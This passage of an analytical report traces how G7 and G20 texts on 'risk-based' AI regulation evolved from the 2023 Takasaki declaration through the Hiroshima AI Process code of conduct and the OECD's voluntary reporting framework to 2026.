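News reports differ on whether Trump said on 19 November that he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of AI. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg report from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) used the same words and credited White House pool reports. But Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quoted the sentence with "globalist" in place of "robust". The Associated Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also reported that he had opposed "globalist" efforts.

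The difference affects whether American policy still fits the Takasaki declaration. A government that opposes only "globalist" regulation could still pass strict laws at home, but one that opposes all robust regulation would reject strict rules even for the most dangerous uses of AI, which is hard to reconcile with making rules stricter as risk rises. Trump had already used the word "globalist" at the United Nations on 22 September, when he rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

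Trump also told the leaders in Shenzhen that they had to be "very careful in managing those bad elements" of AI, so he accepted that the technology had risks. But IANS noted that the excerpts of his remarks included no new executive action, bill or rule to withdraw. The speech alone therefore does not show how his administration would treat a high-risk use such as hiring.

### The G20 statement

By September 2026, the United States had won wide support for limiting new AI rules, in a text that also used the term "risk-based". Innovation ministers from the Group of Twenty (G20), which includes all G7 members, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a joint statement on 2 September. They wrote that technology policies "can be supported by sector-specific, risk-based approaches", and added "where appropriate". This was weaker than the Takasaki declaration, in which the G7 ministers wrote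 that AI policies and regulations "should be" risk-based.

The ministers adopted more detailed guidance in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). They aimed to apply existing sector rules where suitable, and to write new ones only for problems that existing law could not handle. They also agreed to consider what society loses when regulation delays a technology. These principles make new, general AI laws harder to justify, but they do not necessarily mean weak rules, since existing law in areas such as medicine and aviation can be very strict.

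As with the Takasaki declaration, some reports made the G20 text sound firmer than it was. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, correctly described the principles as non-binding. But its summary said they called on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, which neither G20 document does. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reported that the ministers wanted countries to avoid rules that would hinder innovation, although the principles call only for limiting new rules to gaps in the law.

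MeriTalk, an American publication on government technology, described the G20 members as favouring "flexible, risk-based regulation" that relied on existing rules "rather than creating new requirements". In 2023, Reuters had used the same term in a story that linked the G7 with the EU's new law. Journalists could apply the term to both expanding and restraining regulation, and each use had some basis in the text the ministers signed.

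The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all G20 nations had endorsed the principles. The EU could endorse them and keep its AI Act, because the G20 ministers had recognised each member's legal framework and called on members to develop their own policies. The G7 ministers had left themselves similar freedom at Takasaki.

### Evidence of influence

Officials were already calling AI rules risk-based before the Takasaki meeting, so similar wording in a later law does not by itself show that the declaration shaped it. Better evidence would be a government citing the declaration in its reasons for a bill, or a minister relying on it in a parliamentary debate. The strongest evidence would be a draft that changed after April 2023, together with an official's account of how the G7 agreement caused the change.

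The declaration came too late to shape the basic design of several of these policies, though it could have affected later details. The EU's draft law dates from 2021 and Canada's bill from 2022, and NIST and the British government published their approaches in the first three months of 2023. In the opening recitals of the 2026 amendment, EU legislators attributed their changes to experience with the AI Act and consultations, and did not mention the G7. The G20 ministers acknowledged the G20's own earlier AI principles but not the Takasaki declaration.

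The G20 statement does repeat another phrase that was prominent at Takasaki, "data free flow with trust". CSIS traced that idea to a 2019 Davos proposal by Shinzo Abe, then Japan's prime minister, so its reappearance shows that Japan's idea lasted but doesn't show that the 2023 declaration was responsible.

The declaration's influence is most plausible in Japan, which had no AI bill in April 2023 and passed a law two years later. But the Japanese government had already argued for light and flexible rules before the ministers met, so the law's lack of fines may reflect that earlier view rather than the declaration.

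## From Takasaki to the Hiroshima AI Process

Paragraph 47 of the Takasaki declaration, in which the ministers planned G7 talks on generative AI, may have mattered more than the declaration's sentence on risk. The Japan Times (2023) led its 30 April report with the ministers' call to speed up discussions on the responsible use and governance of tools such as ChatGPT. Three weeks later the G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process, and companies were still reporting on its code of conduct in 2026.

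### Paragraph 47 and the leaders' communiqué

The leaders reused most of paragraph 47 in paragraph 38 of the G7's *Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023), dated 20 May. They kept the description of generative AI as "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors" but made the plan firmer:

| | Ministers, 30 April | Leaders, 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | "take stock in the near term" | "immediately take stock" |
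| Next step | "plan to convene future G7 discussions" | "task relevant ministers to establish the Hiroshima AI process" |
| Forum | None specified | A G7 working group, cooperating with the OECD and GPAI |
| Date | None | "by the end of this year" |
| Possible topics | Governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation, responsible use | The same five |
| Outside help | Policy analysis by the OECD, practical projects by GPAI | The same |

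The leaders thus instructed the ministers to hold the planned talks. Their wording is unclear about whether the talks had to begin or finish by the end of the year, but the ministers produced a complete policy framework by 1 December.

The ministers had wanted to discuss disinformation, "including foreign information manipulation". The leaders changed this to foreign information manipulation, "including disinformation". Read strictly, the narrower wording leaves out falsehoods that people spread within their own country.

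The leaders also repeated the Takasaki language on interoperability, including its caveat that policy instruments may vary. But they dropped the ministers' preference for "private sector-led" work on technical standards, and added that AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes suited the EU, which was finishing a binding law, although it isn't known who asked for them.

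The leaders did not carry over the ministers' sentence on risk. Paragraph 38 does not use the term "risk-based" and says instead that governance should keep up with technology in line with values such as fairness, transparency and safety. This counts against reading the Reuters headline literally, because if the ministers had just agreed on a kind of regulation, the leaders' main passage on AI was the obvious place to confirm it. But leaving the sentence out was not a rejection, and the leaders did welcome the ministers' action plan.

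### From talks to a code of conduct

Neither paragraph 47 nor paragraph 38 mentions a code of conduct. On 7 September, after an online meeting, the G7 ministers (2023) committed to writing one. By then the OECD had reported on the members' main concerns about generative AI. These included transparency, disinformation and intellectual property, which the ministers had listed at Takasaki, as well as privacy, fairness and security. The ministers also suggested ten principles for developers of advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose and generative systems.

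On 30 October the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed two finished documents and called on developers to commit to the code. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contains eleven principles. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns the same eleven into more detailed actions. Among other things, developers should:

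- test systems before and after release, including by "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm;
- publish reports on the abilities and limits of significant new systems;
- share information about incidents with governments, researchers and other companies;
- protect model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, from theft;
- help users identify AI-generated content, for example with watermarks.

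The eleventh principle, on data quality, personal data and intellectual property, was missing from the September list, so copyright, one of the topics named at Takasaki, was added late. The code only encourages developers to adopt "appropriate safeguards" for it. In six months the G7's attention had shifted towards what the most powerful models might do. The code is more specific about dangers that paragraph 47 does not mention, such as AI that helps people build biological or nuclear weapons, finds ways to break into computer systems, or copies itself.

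The G7 ministers (2023) completed the package on 1 December. Their "comprehensive policy framework" combined the OECD report, the principles, the code and a set of joint projects. It extended the eleven principles, where relevant, to everyone who develops, supplies or uses advanced AI. It also added a twelfth principle, that they should improve digital literacy and share information about new risks.

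The code is voluntary, and the leaders' call for companies to commit to it created no legal duty. In September the G7 ministers had written that governments could apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination of these.

### Who should take a "risk-based approach"

At Takasaki, the ministers applied "risk-based" to "AI policies and regulations". The G7 later used "risk-based approach" five times in the Hiroshima code of conduct and three times in the guiding principles, always about what organisations should do.

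Under the code, as under the American NIST framework, developers judge their own risks. The code does call on organisations not to develop or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but it does not assign a regulator to decide which risks are substantial.

The G7 still applied the term to governments, though. In the December framework, the G7 ministers wrote that the principles could inform "our policymaking efforts, following a risk-based approach", as they developed more detailed rules for advanced AI. In the code, the G7 asks organisations to act while governments develop those rules. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) likewise presented the voluntary code as a complement to the AI Act, which would provide "risk-based, legally binding rules".

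At the end of 2023, G7 governments were using "risk-based" to describe both companies' voluntary conduct and their own rules. But the emphasis had changed since April. In December the ministers mentioned the risk-based approach only in passing, in a document mostly about what companies and other organisations should do.

Other parts of the Takasaki text changed in similar ways. In their October statement, the G7 leaders hoped to foster an "open and enabling environment" that would maximise AI's benefits "while mitigating its risks". The ministers had wanted risk-based regulation for almost exactly this purpose, but the leaders left out the regulation. The "five principles" that Japanese newspapers had emphasised also reappear in the code, now addressed to organisations instead of governments.

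### What organisations report to the OECD

When the G7 published the code, it also promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations followed it. In 2024 its members asked the OECD to work out how, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). Brookings, an American think tank, traces the request to a commitment the ministers made in Trento that March, and describes a trial of the reporting system that summer. The OECD launched the system on 7 February 2025 and published responses from the first 19 companies in April, according to *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

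Organisations take part by answering a set of questions, and the OECD puts their answers online. Developers, suppliers and users of advanced AI can all report, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The questions cover seven themes, which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) lists:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks
2. Managing risks and securing information
3. Reporting to the public
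4. Internal governance and handling of incidents
5. Showing where content came from and whether AI made it
6. Research and investment
7. Advancing human and global interests

The OECD's secretariat does not assess or verify the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A report therefore shows what an organisation is willing to state in public, without confirming that the organisation does what it describes. Critics and customers can then hold the organisation to those statements.

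Participation is still modest. The OECD counted 25 reports published in 2025. It says its analysis of that first round covers all 25, but the abstract of *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) gives the number of organisations as 20.

A revised version followed on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7's digital ministers met in Paris. According to the OECD (2026), it has a simpler form for small firms and separate questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, so readers can count the organisations that report a practice and read how they carry it out.

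When the new version appeared, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September, so many of those that had pledged had not yet reported. They still have time, because the OECD first asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis, but in November gave the date as 15 January 2027.

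The number of reports rose from 25 to 31. The OECD (2026) designed the revision to reach "beyond large model developers", so some of the growth may come from organisations that use other companies' models. The rise therefore does not show that more developers of powerful AI, for whom the code was written, are following it.

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations that answered build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those described specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems that an agent can reach. This is a significant gap, at least in what organisations report, because an agent with access to a company's payment system can do damage that the same model could not do in a chat window.

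### Precursor or cause

Paragraph 47 was clearly a textual precursor of the Hiroshima AI Process. The leaders reused its wording, and in September the ministers wrote that they were building on their April discussions. There is much weaker evidence that it was also a cause, and that without it the leaders would have done nothing about generative AI, or something different.

The G7 leaders would probably have discussed generative AI anyway. A source quoted in a Yomiuri article published by Asia News Network (2023) said every minister at Takasaki talked about AI, and Matsumoto called discussion of generative AI "urgent" after the meeting. Before ChatGPT existed, Japan, which chaired both meetings, had already planned to work on AI.

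The similar wording could also have a common source. If the same officials were preparing both texts in April, paragraph 47 may have been an early version of a plan already intended for the summit. A draft of the communiqué from before 30 April would help to settle this. In the final version, the G7 leaders credited the digital ministers' meeting with the action plan on AI but not with the idea of talks on generative AI, so that version doesn't help.

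The code of conduct has other possible origins. The European Commission wrote that it first announced its intention to work on a code at a US-EU Trade and Technology Council meeting on 31 May 2023, and then developed it with G7 partners. The Commission dates the start of the Hiroshima process to the leaders' summit and does not mention Takasaki. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by the American company Inflection AI, says that the code builds on commitments made at the White House in July.

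These accounts are compatible. The G7 could have provided the forum, the Commission could have proposed the code, and the White House commitments could have supplied some of its content. The Commission had an interest in stressing its own part, but the date it gives fits the G7 texts. Those from April and May contain no code, and by September the G7 had committed to one.

The early wording of the plan for talks therefore very likely came from Takasaki, but the evidence that Takasaki shaped the resulting code is weak. The ministers may still have made the leaders' decision easier. By 30 April all seven governments and the EU had accepted a list of topics and a role for the OECD, so the leaders' envoys had less to negotiate.

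### What became of the term after 2023

Later G7 presidencies continued the Hiroshima process. In Verona and Trento in March 2024, G7 ministers promised to advance its principles and code and repeated the caveat that policy instruments may vary. They wanted a balance between innovation and "appropriate guardrails". They did not repeat the sentence on risk-based regulation alongside these commitments, though it would have fitted there.

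G7 ministers met in Montreal in December 2025 to discuss competitiveness and economic security (G7, 2025). The Japanese ministry METI, in *State Minister Ino Participates in the G7* (2025), summarised the results on AI as a roadmap for its adoption and a plan to help small firms use it. The closest the summary came to regulation was a recommendation for clear guidance on regulatory matters. It does not use the term "risk-based", but as with METI's Takasaki summary, this is weak evidence about the declaration itself.

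The G7 ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026, issued in Paris, does not use the term "risk-based". The ministers acknowledged the Hiroshima AI Process, praised the revised reporting framework and called for a "pro-innovation approach" to AI's risks. They said those risks included cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons. Neither of the declaration's two sections on AI mentions regulating it, so the ministers had no occasion to say what kind of regulation they wanted.

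The G7 ministers still described their own policymaking as risk-based on 1 December 2023, but not in May 2026. The change probably came gradually, as their meetings turned from governing AI to encouraging its use. They did not formally reject the principle, and the term appeared again in the G20 ministers' statement that September.

The Takasaki language on interoperability had a clearer influence. In Paris the ministers described the reporting framework as a way to "advance coherence" between methods of assessing AI risks. They also planned new discussions to make those methods easier to compare, an aim from paragraph 43 of the Takasaki declaration.
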